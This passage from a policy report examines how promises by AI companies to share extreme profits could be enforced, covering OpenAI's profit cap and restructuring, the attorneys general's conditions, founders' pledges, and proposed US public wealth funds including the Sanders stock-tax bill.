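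A company that refuses to hand over $264 billion will probably also refuse to pay the distributor's legal fees, even if it had promised to. The contract should therefore require the company to put money for legal costs into an independent account years in advance.

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest giving the distributor access to any AI that could help the company in court. If the company's AI could outargue every human lawyer and find loopholes that no judge had considered, money alone wouldn't make the contest fair. But because the company would control the AI it lent, it could provide a weaker version, read the distributor's questions, or cut off access during the trial. An independent organisation could hold a complete copy for the distributor, although someone might steal it. If a rival company had AI of similar quality, the distributor could buy access from the rival instead. Equal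 access is therefore hardest to arrange when one company is far ahead, which is also when that company is most able to defy the courts.

O'Keefe has said that Leike's criticism helped inspire his work on AI that follows the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) similarly proposes that developers add legal rules to the safety and ethical standards they already write for their models. If a company relied on AI for most of its work, and that AI refused to forge evidence or threaten a witness, managers would have to find people willing to do it. But the AI could still help them search for lawful loopholes, and a company that controlled the AI's training could try to remove the restriction.

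## What AI companies have promised so far, and what became of the promises

No AI company has earned a windfall yet, so no court has had to enforce a promise to share one. But OpenAI made such a promise in 2019 and withdrew it in 2025, while it was still losing money. The founders of its rival Anthropic have promised most of their shares to charity. Google made a smaller promise in 2004, long before it was a leading AI developer.

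### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a company that investors could buy into, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power. OpenAI (2019) announced that investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and that anything above that would belong to the nonprofit.

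TechCrunch pointed out at the time that the cap on a $10 million investment in that round would matter only once the investment had returned $1 billion. If the investor's share of profits came to $900 million, the nonprofit would get nothing. If it came to $4 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $3 billion.

OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor separately and expected later caps to be lower. Microsoft was not in the first round, according to Fortune (2019), so its maximum return could not be inferred from the cap of 100 times. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a discussion forum post, describes OpenAI as a company that tends to negotiate caps rather than a "capped-profit company". It also cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would pass 600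 after ten years and 3,800 after twenty. Hardly any company's profits grow that fast for that long, so the nonprofit might never have received much.

In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was committed to its mission "legally and personally", but that it "may update our implementation as the world changes". The cap on returns was part of that implementation, so OpenAI had not promised to keep it unchanged. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that the mission came first, even if that meant losing their whole stake.

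### How OpenAI removed it

By 2025, investors had made it expensive for OpenAI to keep the cap. Tens of billions of dollars in recent funding depended on a restructuring, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), and one round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank required it by the end of the year. A well-drafted guarantee would have imposed a financial penalty for dropping the cap.

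When the restructuring took effect in October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, and every investor's capped claim became ordinary stock with no limit on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake that OpenAI's *Our structure* valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft got roughly 27%, and employees and other investors got the remaining 47%.

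The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to obtain more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price exceeds that level, the more shares the Foundation gets.

The change didn't require anyone to break a contract. The investors wanted it, Microsoft agreed in return for its stake and new partnership terms, and the nonprofit's board approved it unanimously after taking advice from independent financial advisers. Both sides of the promise agreed to cancel it, but they were nearly the same party, since the nonprofit that was owed the money controlled the company that would owe it.

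### What the nonprofit gave up

Whether the Foundation made a good bargain depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cites an estimate by the columnist Matt Levine that the old caps added up to about $272 billion. In the table below, "value" means everything the company will ever pay its owners, in today's money. The figures for the old terms assume that the nonprofit would have received nothing until everyone else reached their caps, and everything afterwards. Those for the new terms assume a constant 26% share and leave out the warrant. The third column shows the old terms if the caps had first risen by 20% a year for ten years, to $1.68 trillion.

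| Company's value | Old terms, caps of $272 billion | Old terms, caps of $1.68 trillion | New terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | nothing | nothing | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $3.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $30.9 trillion | $30.6 trillion | $29.2 trillion | $8.0 trillion |

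The journalist Garrison Lovely calculated the last value by combining the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth with Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share. The other values are round numbers, though an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might go public at as much as $1 trillion.

With caps of $272 billion, the nonprofit does better under the new terms only if the company is worth less than $368 billion. With the higher caps, that threshold is about $2.3 trillion. The warrant can't make up the difference at the highest valuation in the table, because the Foundation would have to own about 95% of the company to match the old terms. New share issues will also shrink its stake. If OpenAI issued one new share for every ten that exist, the stake would fall from 26% to 23.6%.

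The best argument for the new terms is that OpenAI would have been a smaller company under the old ones. A reader of the same article on LessWrong, a discussion site, wrote that the nonprofit may have accepted a smaller share of a more valuable company, and that nobody can tell which share is worth more without a proper model. The table gives a rough answer. If OpenAI is worth $1 trillion without the cap, the nonprofit gains from the change only if the cap would have kept the company's value below $532 billion. That is believable with so much funding at stake. But if OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion without the cap, the cap would have had to keep its value below $8.3 trillion, a reduction of almost three-quarters.

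So the Foundation probably gained in the ordinary cases and lost in the extreme ones. That may be a sensible trade for a charity that wants money soon. OpenAI's chair wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". But it is a bad trade for anyone who saw the cap as insurance against a few people owning nearly everything, because the cap insured against the extreme cases.

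Even so, 26% is a large share. If OpenAI earned $2.53 trillion before tax in a year, paid 21% in tax and distributed the rest, the Foundation would receive about $520 billion. Under the illustrative Windfall Clause, the distributor would get $264 billion.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI had first planned to free the company entirely from the nonprofit's control. It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025 after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit was incorporated, and California, where it operates. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice notes in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". The guarantee to everybody therefore had an official with the power to defend it, unlike most such promises.

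Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spent a year on the review and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. She agreed not to object on several conditions:

- The nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model.
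- The attorney general receives advance notice of major changes in how OpenAI is governed.

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement with similar terms. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But the nonprofit's control lasts only while it holds a special class of shares, and its board may give them up. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to losing that control, to a change in the company's mission or to a sale of the company, but it doesn't need the attorney general's permission. An attorney general who objected could use that time to try to persuade the board or to prepare a lawsuit.

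The conditions mostly protect control and safety. The company must supply the nonprofit with any staff, research and AI models it reasonably needs, free of charge. The agreement sets no minimum for the Foundation's stake, its annual spending, or how much of the world must benefit. California's attorney general relied on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit, but a fair price for giving up the cap does not guarantee a share to anyone outside OpenAI.

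Critics differ over what this control is worth. Lovely, in *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* (2025), calls the protections "modest but meaningful" but regrets the loss of caps that might have brought the nonprofit trillions. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen considers the control "illusory" because the nonprofit has never imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). OpenAI considers the control real. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), it told California's attorney general that a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

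The overlap between the boards supports Weissman. When the restructuring closed, everyone on the Foundation's board except the head of the safety committee also sat on the company's board. These directors must decide, for example, whether the Foundation should sell shares to fund its grants, and a sale could lower the share price of the company they also run.

### What the Foundation has paid so far

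At the end of 2025 the Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion, more than any other American charity's. They consisted of $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or 0.025% of its year-end holdings.

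That comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation started the year with only $14 million and received its shares in late October. Giving has since grown. According to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), the Foundation approved $1 billion of grants in the eight months to early December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million. Taylor had announced an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but set no deadline. At $1 billion every eight months, granting the full $25 billion would take almost 17 years.

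The OpenAI Foundation has no legal minimum for its annual spending because, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy explains, it is not legally a private foundation. American private foundations must generally spend about 5% of their assets each year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be more than $8 billion. Nor does anyone have a right to a payment from it. Its holdings would come to $21 each if divided equally among roughly eight billion people. The Foundation has chosen to fund research and charities instead, which may do more good than paying everyone $21 but does not give everyone a share.

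### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated to it until 2017, sued it for turning a charity into a business. If Musk had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to give the nonprofit as much as $150 billion, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI's lawyer argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, so there was no charitable trust to enforce.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge agreed and dismissed the claims, so the court never decided who was right. Musk had argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the profit caps. According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI answered that its for-profit company had existed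 since 2019. Musk announced an appeal the day after the verdict and, according to The Decoder (2026), called the verdict a "calendar technicality".

Time limits on lawsuits could defeat many attempts to enforce a long-term guarantee. They help a Windfall Clause when they stop shareholders from challenging an old promise, but they hurt the public when a company weakens its promise in stages. OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019, took much larger investments later and removed the cap on investors' returns in 2025. Someone who sues at the first stage may be told that the charity hasn't lost anything yet, while someone who waits until the last may be told that it is too late because the trouble began years ago. A contract could avoid this by stating that each weakening of the terms starts a new period for suing.

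Musk could at least claim a donor's interest in how OpenAI used his money. Most people have given OpenAI nothing, so they must rely on the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes Jennings as being "not shy to go into the courtroom". But attorneys general leave office, and their successors may have other priorities.

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

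Anthropic's arrangements separate money from control. The company filed to go public in October 2026, and Fortune's article on the filing, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, reports that each of its seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If each owned 2% of a company worth $1 trillion, the pledges would total $112 billion, or 11.2% of the company. They would not affect the other 88.8%, because the founders can pledge only their own shares.

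A personal pledge like this states an intention. A founder who changed their mind would lose some reputation, and perhaps some employees who joined because of the pledge, but would probably owe nobody anything. A court might enforce the pledge if the founder had signed an agreement with a particular charity, but no one could sue over a promise to give to good causes in general.

A completed gift is much firmer than a pledge. Once a founder transfers shares to a charity, the founder can't take them back, even if they become worth fifty times as much. But the founder may still influence how the charity spends the money. For a universal share, the spending matters as much as the transfer, because a founder can fulfill an 80% pledge by funding research that most people never hear of.

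Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, but this power doesn't entitle it to any of the profits. Its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, so a higher share price doesn't make them richer. They could choose directors who favoured sharing profits, but those directors would still have duties to shareholders. The trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended.

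A single share held through the founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything other than those board seats. The founders can therefore give away 80% of their equity without losing that vote. This removes one common reason for a founder to delay giving, the fear of losing control, but the recipients would get wealth without much say. The founders' control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

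### Google's 1% and the Giving Pledge

When Google went public in 2004, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wrote to future shareholders that they intended to contribute "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form" to a new foundation. The next year the company gave the Google Foundation $90 million. Google kept much of its other charitable work in Google.org, a division of the company that could also invest in businesses and lobby.

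Google's parent, Alphabet, earned about $100 billion after tax in 2024, so 1% would be $1 billion for that year alone. But "in some form" could cover staff time, free advertising or software as well as cash, and the company decides what each is worth. An outsider would therefore struggle to prove whether Google had kept its promise.

Personal pledges have a longer record. Since 2010 more than 200 very rich people and couples have signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give most of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. Its organisers call it a moral commitment, not a legal contract. In *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American think tank, found that 8 of the 22 American signers who had died had given away half their wealth by the time they died. Among the living Americans who signed in the first year, only one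 couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given away half.

These numbers may make the signers look worse than they are, since wills can take years to settle and the living still have time to give. Many also gave large sums but grew richer anyway because their shares rose faster than they could give. AI founders could have the same problem, since their shares may rise even faster. Someone who promises 80% and gives away $1 billion a year falls further behind whenever the rest of the fortune grows by more than that. Transferring a fixed fraction of the shares at the start avoids this, because the charity's part then grows at the same rate as the founder's.

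### The five questions

The table applies the five questions from the lottery example to the promises of money. It leaves out Anthropic's trust, which can elect directors but has no claim on profits.

| | OpenAI's cap | OpenAI Foundation's shares | Anthropic founders' pledges | Google's 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The company and the investors who signed | The company, as with any shareholder, and the Foundation, which must serve its mission | Each founder, probably only morally | Probably nobody |
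| What triggers payment? | An investor reaching a privately negotiated limit | A dividend or share sale, then a decision to make grants | The founder's decision | The company's decision |
| Who may sue? | The nonprofit, or an attorney general on the public's behalf | The Foundation as a shareholder, or an attorney general | A charity with a signed agreement, otherwise probably nobody | Probably nobody |
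| What could a court order? | Payment of the excess to the nonprofit | Respect for the Foundation's rights and mission, but no payment to individuals | Payment to that charity | Probably nothing |
| Who can change it? | OpenAI and its investors, if the attorneys general don't object | The Foundation's board, after notice to the attorneys general for major changes | The founder | The company |

### Whether anyone has signed a Windfall Clause

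No leading AI company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI came closest. It helped fund the 2020 report by O'Keefe and colleagues, whose lead author had an OpenAI address by the time it appeared. The report also discussed OpenAI's profit cap as one variant of the clause. OpenAI has since moved on to other ideas, including a 5% stake for the US government, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026).

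Investors who refused to put tens of billions into a company that capped their returns might still accept a clause that imposed a moderate charge on extreme profits. But they would have to agree to it in writing, and the charge would have to be owed to a distributor that the company did not control. Otherwise, later investors could refuse to fund the next round unless the clause was removed.

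## Public funds that would own shares in AI companies

In 2026, Americans debated two plans for a public fund that would own shares in AI companies. Under OpenAI's plan, the companies would donate 5% of their shares, while under the other the government would take 50%. Either fund would gain value as share prices rose, even in years when the companies made no profit and would owe nothing under a Windfall Clause.

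### Buying shares, accepting them or taxing them

A state can buy shares. In August 2025 the US government acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel by converting subsidies into stock at $20.47 a share, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. By July 2026 Intel's share price had risen nearly 400%, as Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reports, though other chip stocks had also done well.

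Norway and Alaska built their funds with oil money. Economists of the left and right have warned that the US government would have to borrow to build one, because it spends more than it collects, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026). At 4% interest, borrowing $7 trillion to buy shares would cost $280 billion a year. The market price of a share already includes the growth that investors expect, so the public would come out well ahead only if AI companies did even better than expected.

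Donated shares cost the government nothing, but the companies decide how many to give and what they want in return.

A tax payable in stock takes that decision away from them. To give the public half, a company would double its number of shares and hand the new ones to the Treasury, so someone who owned 10% of it would then own 5%. The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz designed such a tax for AI companies. They explain in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that they prefer stock to cash because technology billionaires hold their wealth mostly in stock, while governments have got used to collecting only money. They add, in a passage quoted in Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* (2026), that the Treasury would receive the same classes of shares as other investors. A company could then no longer gain by reporting high profits to its shareholders and low ones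 to the tax authorities.

Sam Altman once proposed a slower version, in which companies above a certain size would pay a public fund 2.5% of their market value in shares every year, according to Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. If the fund never sold any shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after 28.

### OpenAI's fund and the 5% donation

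OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI companies and the many other firms that adopt AI, and it could pay its returns directly to citizens. A diversified fund would be safer than one that held only AI laboratories, and it would still earn something if most of the gains went to other industries. But the paper left governments and companies to work out where the fund would get its first assets, and it described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

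In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. Altman wanted every leading American laboratory to give the same percentage to a fund modelled on Alaska's. OpenAI's March funding round had valued the company at $852 billion, so its 5% would be worth $42.6 billion, about as much as two years of payments under the tax Altman had proposed earlier. Tom's Hardware notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part.

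A deal would probably need an act of Congress. The government took its Intel stake under a law that subsidises chip factories, and no such law covers AI laboratories, according to Axios. Congress would also have to approve regular payments to citizens, because the Constitution requires a law before money can leave the Treasury. OpenAI's directors would have to justify the gift to shareholders under the rules on corporate donations described earlier.

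The timing made people suspicious. Six days before the report appeared, OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour with the administration. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call voluntary deals of this kind a form of bribery, in which companies trade shares for weaker regulation. They expect any such stake to carry no voting rights and think this administration or the next could cancel it without asking the public.

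If the government accepts shares from a company while deciding whether to approve its product, outsiders can't tell what the public gave up in return. That makes the offer a weak guarantee even if it isn't corrupt.

### What the Sanders bill would do

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues for the bill on the grounds that AI models learned from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He therefore regards AI as a public resource, like Alaska's oil.

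The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in sales from at least one of four activities:

- AI data centres
- chips and other computing equipment for AI
- advanced robotics
- AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations

Because the list includes hardware, the fund would still earn money if income shifted from software to the owners of chips and robots, as Growiec and colleagues predict. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects to how far the list extends beyond the famous laboratories. The definition also covers foreign companies, although an American court would struggle to make a Taiwanese chipmaker issue shares to the US Treasury.

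The threshold creates a cliff. A robotics company worth $2 billion owes nothing if it sells $199 million of robots in a year, but at $201 million it owes a 50% stake in itself. Splitting into two companies under the same owners wouldn't avoid this, because the bill counts their combined sales.

Each company would issue enough new shares for the Treasury to hold 50% of every class. Sanders describes this as a one-time tax, but whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. A company that underpaid would owe 60% instead of 50%.

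Taking half of every class of shares would have odd effects on companies with unusual structures. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake would shrink to 13%, and the Treasury would hold as many of the special shares that appoint OpenAI's directors as the Foundation does. Anthropic would have to issue a second copy of the one share that now carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, but two shares cannot both carry a majority. The bill leaves the Treasury to resolve such problems by regulation.

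A company with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them, so that the public received shares only in the AI part. After the split, the AI company could not lend to or invest in other kinds of business, share directors with them, or form joint ventures with them. No firm with other kinds of business could own a stake in it either. Read literally, that rule would force Microsoft to give up its 27% of OpenAI. Ninety days is very little time to divide a company like Google, whose search engine and AI models share staff, data and computers.

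A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund. The president would choose the members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Five of the seats would go to people with backgrounds in labour, managing large funds, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. Members would serve for five years and could not own a stake in a covered company. They also could not work for one for five years after leaving the commission.

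**Votes.** The commission would vote the fund's shares and fill as many seats on each company's board as the shares allowed. Half the votes would usually be enough to block a decision but not to force one through. The fund's representatives would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when these conflicted with the company's financial interests. No shareholder could sue them for this, so they would avoid the problem that Henry Ford faced. Their goals would not include high returns, although the payments to the public would depend on them.

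Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care, education and housing. The bill says only that this money is "authorized to be appropriated", so Congress would have to pass another law to release it. Nobody would have a right to a direct payment, and Congress could put all of the money into housing.

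### What each fund would pay

Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 50% stake in the covered companies would be worth $7 trillion. That implies a total value of $14 trillion, of which OpenAI accounts for about 6%. The table divides the whole payout equally among 340 million Americans and does not deduct running costs.

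| Fund | Value | 5% a year | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gives 5% | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| All companies covered by the bill give 5% | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| The bill takes 50% | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| The bill takes 50%, then prices fall by 40% | $4.2 trillion | $210 billion | $618 |

The office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. The government would lose no money it had spent, since it would have paid nothing for the shares. But the public would still bear half of any loss, which could reduce a payment that people had come to rely on.

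These sums are small because they use today's valuations, and either fund would pay more in a windfall. If the company in the earlier examples earned $2.53 trillion, paid 21% tax and distributed the rest, a half share would bring in about $1 trillion, or $2,900 per American, and a 5% share would bring in $290 per American. The illustrative Windfall Clause would raise only $33 per person from the same profits, but it would cover everyone in the world.

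Both American funds leave out the rest of the world. The bill's findings state that the wealth AI generates "must benefit humanity", because humanity's knowledge made AI possible. By that reasoning, a novelist in Nigeria whose books helped train a model has as good a claim as one in Vermont. If the fund shared its $350 billion with everyone alive, each person would get about $44 a year.

### Where the cash would come from

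Most of the fund's wealth would be the value of its shares, which people could not spend directly. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares and that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. Sanders also acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. A company that is losing money on research and computing power seldom pays a dividend, because it would first have to raise the money from other investors.

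Even profitable companies would have difficulty paying enough in dividends for the fund to receive 5% of its value in cash each year. The covered companies would have to pay out 5% of their total market value, or $700 billion a year, and half of that would go to other shareholders. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would have to pay $250 billion a year at a market value of $5 trillion. A company valued at 30 times its annual profit could not pay 5% even if it distributed everything it earned. If dividends were 1% of market value, which is closer to what large American companies usually pay, each American would get about $206 a year.

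OpenAI's donation has the same limitation. For the fund to pay $6 a person from dividends, OpenAI would have to distribute $42.6 billion a year among all its shareholders.

A fund could also raise cash by selling shares, but readers disagree about whether the Sanders bill allows this. Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that the fund could regularly sell some. Under the bill, no payout "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares. That seems to stop Congress from demanding a payment so large that the commission has to sell shares, but it doesn't clearly stop the commission from selling for other reasons, such as reducing risk.

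Selling shares would gradually reduce the public's control. If the fund sold 5% of its holdings every year, its half share would fall to about 30% after ten years. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the stake is large enough for the fund to sell some shares without losing influence. But the power to block decisions depends on having half the votes, so if a company's other shareholders voted together, the fund would lose that power with its first sale.

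The two professors also suggest using the shares to back government borrowing. The Treasury could then pay citizens before the companies paid dividends, but taxpayers would owe the money if the dividends never came.

### Whether the Constitution allows a tax in stock

Shareholders would almost certainly challenge the tax, probably by arguing first that it takes their property without the just compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. But courts do not normally treat a tax as a taking, and the Supreme Court called this "beyond dispute" in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013).

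But two years later, in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, the court ruled for raisin growers whom the government had ordered to hand over part of their crop, 47% of it in one year. The court held that the government had to pay because it had taken the raisins themselves. Shareholders would compare their stock to the raisins. The government would answer that the raisin programme was a price-support scheme, not a tax.

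Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on an older case about a tax paid in oyster shells. Maryland required oyster packers to give the state some of their empty shells, which it put back in Chesapeake Bay for young oysters to grow on. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in 1929, reasoning that shells were "ordinary articles of commerce" and that the state could have demanded money instead. Shares in a listed company are easier to buy and sell than oyster shells, so the case is a good precedent for the general idea of paying tax in goods.

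The oyster-shell precedent is less helpful for the rest of the bill because the shells carried no voting rights. The Treasury would receive half the votes in each company along with the shares, and its representatives could act against the company's financial interests. A judge might conclude that the government was taking over companies and calling it a tax. Courts look at how a measure works as well as its name, so a tax in non-voting shares at a lower rate would be easier to defend. But it would also give the public less control, which is one of the two things Sanders wants.

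The Constitution also requires Congress to divide direct taxes among the states by population. Vermont has about 0.2% of the American population, so if the stock tax were direct, the people of Vermont would have to supply about $13 billion of the $7 trillion, even if the state had no AI companies. Nobody could collect the tax that way. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts taxes on income from this rule, but a company would owe the stock tax even if it had no income.

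The bill's drafters call it an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity" because an excise, a tax on doing something, doesn't have to be apportioned among the states by population. *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911), in which the Supreme Court upheld a tax on doing business as a corporation, gives them some support. But that tax rose with the company's income. Under the bill, a company owes half of its stock whether it sells $201 million or $201 billion of AI, which makes the measure look more like a tax on owning the company.

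The Supreme Court has not settled whether Congress can tax wealth in this way. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), it upheld a tax on Americans who owned shares in certain foreign companies, but it deliberately did not rule on whether Congress can tax holdings or net worth. A 50% tax would be a risky first test. If the government lost in court after several years, it might have to return the shares, and Congress would already have spent dividends that belonged to someone else.

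A donation raises neither problem, because the owner consents.

### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owns half of an AI company gains when the company's profits rise, while also deciding which AI products are safe to sell. Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and security expert Bruce Schneier argue in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) that this would make public officials friendlier to the companies. If Nvidia's value doubled, so would the value of the fund's Nvidia shares, so they expect the fund's managers to promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They also fear that the government would relax regulations, tolerate the exploitation of workers and protect the companies from competitors.

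The conflict grows with the size of the stake. Suppose a safety rule would reduce the value of the covered companies by 1%, or $140 billion. Under the Sanders bill, the fund would lose $70 billion, and each American's yearly payment would fall by about $10. That is hardly enough to turn voters against a rule that protects them, but the loss would matter to a Treasury official who had already promised the money to hospitals.

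Sanders and Schneier's main evidence comes from Norway. The state's fund owns large stakes in oil companies, which do not seem to have become greener as a result. They think dependence on these companies has held back Norwegian climate policy, and they make the same criticism of American public pension funds, whose managers have a duty to earn returns. The Norwegian example is suggestive, but Norway also taxes oil, and thousands of Norwegians work in the industry. Its government might have been just as cautious about climate policy without owning any shares.

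The senator's bill deals with part of this objection. The commission would have to pursue safety and workers' welfare rather than returns, and publish its votes every quarter. It could not use its votes to coordinate competing companies. That last rule is important because a fund that owns half of two rivals gains nothing when one takes customers from the other, and would earn more if both raised their prices. But these rules bind only the commission, not the members of Congress who spend the dividends or the agencies that regulate AI.

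OpenAI's voluntary stake would create the conflict of interest at a smaller scale and with fewer safeguards. Axios points out that the government would have a financial interest in the outcome when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. It would also have a reason to favour OpenAI over other laboratories if they refused to contribute. A diversified fund like the one in OpenAI's April paper would have much less reason to protect any particular company.

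Sanders and Schneier would separate the two goals. To raise money, they would tax data centres' electricity use, as Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed, or tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. To influence how companies behave, they would have governments build their own AI models to compete with private ones. Their example is Apertus, a model that Swiss public researchers trained on public supercomputers with properly licensed data. They concede that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the best commercial models, which limits the pressure it can put on the companies that make them.

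An energy tax does not fully remove the conflict either. A government that depended on it would lose revenue if a safety rule slowed data centre construction. Still, the government would have little reason to care which company built the data centres, and it would collect money even from laboratories that made no profit. But the public would own no shares in the companies. If AI came to use far less electricity for the same work, revenue could fall while shareholders grew richer. A later Congress would then have to raise the tax over the companies' objections.

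### Bailouts

Kimball (2026) warns in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that public ownership would give the government reasons to make sure AI companies never failed. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund to rescue an insolvent company. But Congress could pay for a rescue out of ordinary taxes, or an agency could give a struggling company large contracts before it became insolvent. Voters might welcome either step if their payment had just fallen from $1,000 to $600.

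The government might want to rescue a large AI company even if it owned no shares, because hospitals, banks and the army could depend on the company's models. Owning shares would add another reason for a bailout that may already be hard to refuse, but it would also give taxpayers half of the recovery if the rescue worked.

### Whether investors would stay

Critics quoted in Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) expect the tax to put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI work abroad. Under the bill, the tax would usually still apply to an AI company that moved its head office abroad but kept most of its old shareholders, or kept its managers and at least a quarter of its staff, assets or income in the United States. These rules can do little about new AI companies founded abroad.

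Economists often say that a tax on existing wealth does little harm to investment, as long as investors believe it will never be repeated. The Sanders bill does not meet that condition, because start-ups would owe half their shares once they reached $200 million in sales. Someone who bought 10% of a new company would therefore expect to end up with 5% if it succeeded.

The rule on new shares is a bigger problem for companies that need to raise money. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the tax, and the fund and private shareholders each own half, or $50 billion. The company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre worth $10 billion, and it must give the fund an equal number of shares for free. The company is now worth $110 billion, and the fund still owns half, or $55 billion. The new investors own $10 billion, which leaves the original private shareholders with $45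 billion, $5 billion less than before, even though the data centre is worth what it cost.

More generally, if a company worth *V* raises an amount *I* by selling shares and spends it on a project worth *G*, the original private shareholders gain only if

$$\frac{V+G}{2}-I>\frac{V}{2},\quad\text{that is,}\quad G>2I.$$

If a company issues new shares to pay for a project, its existing shareholders will approve only if the project is worth more than twice what it costs. They would approve any project worth more than its cost if the company used its profits or borrowed the money, because the public fund would then bear half the expense. The rule against diluting the fund's stake therefore does the most harm to young laboratories that have no profits and cannot borrow cheaply, and it encourages the others to borrow. Without the rule, a company could reduce the public's share to almost nothing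 by issuing new stock to friendly investors.

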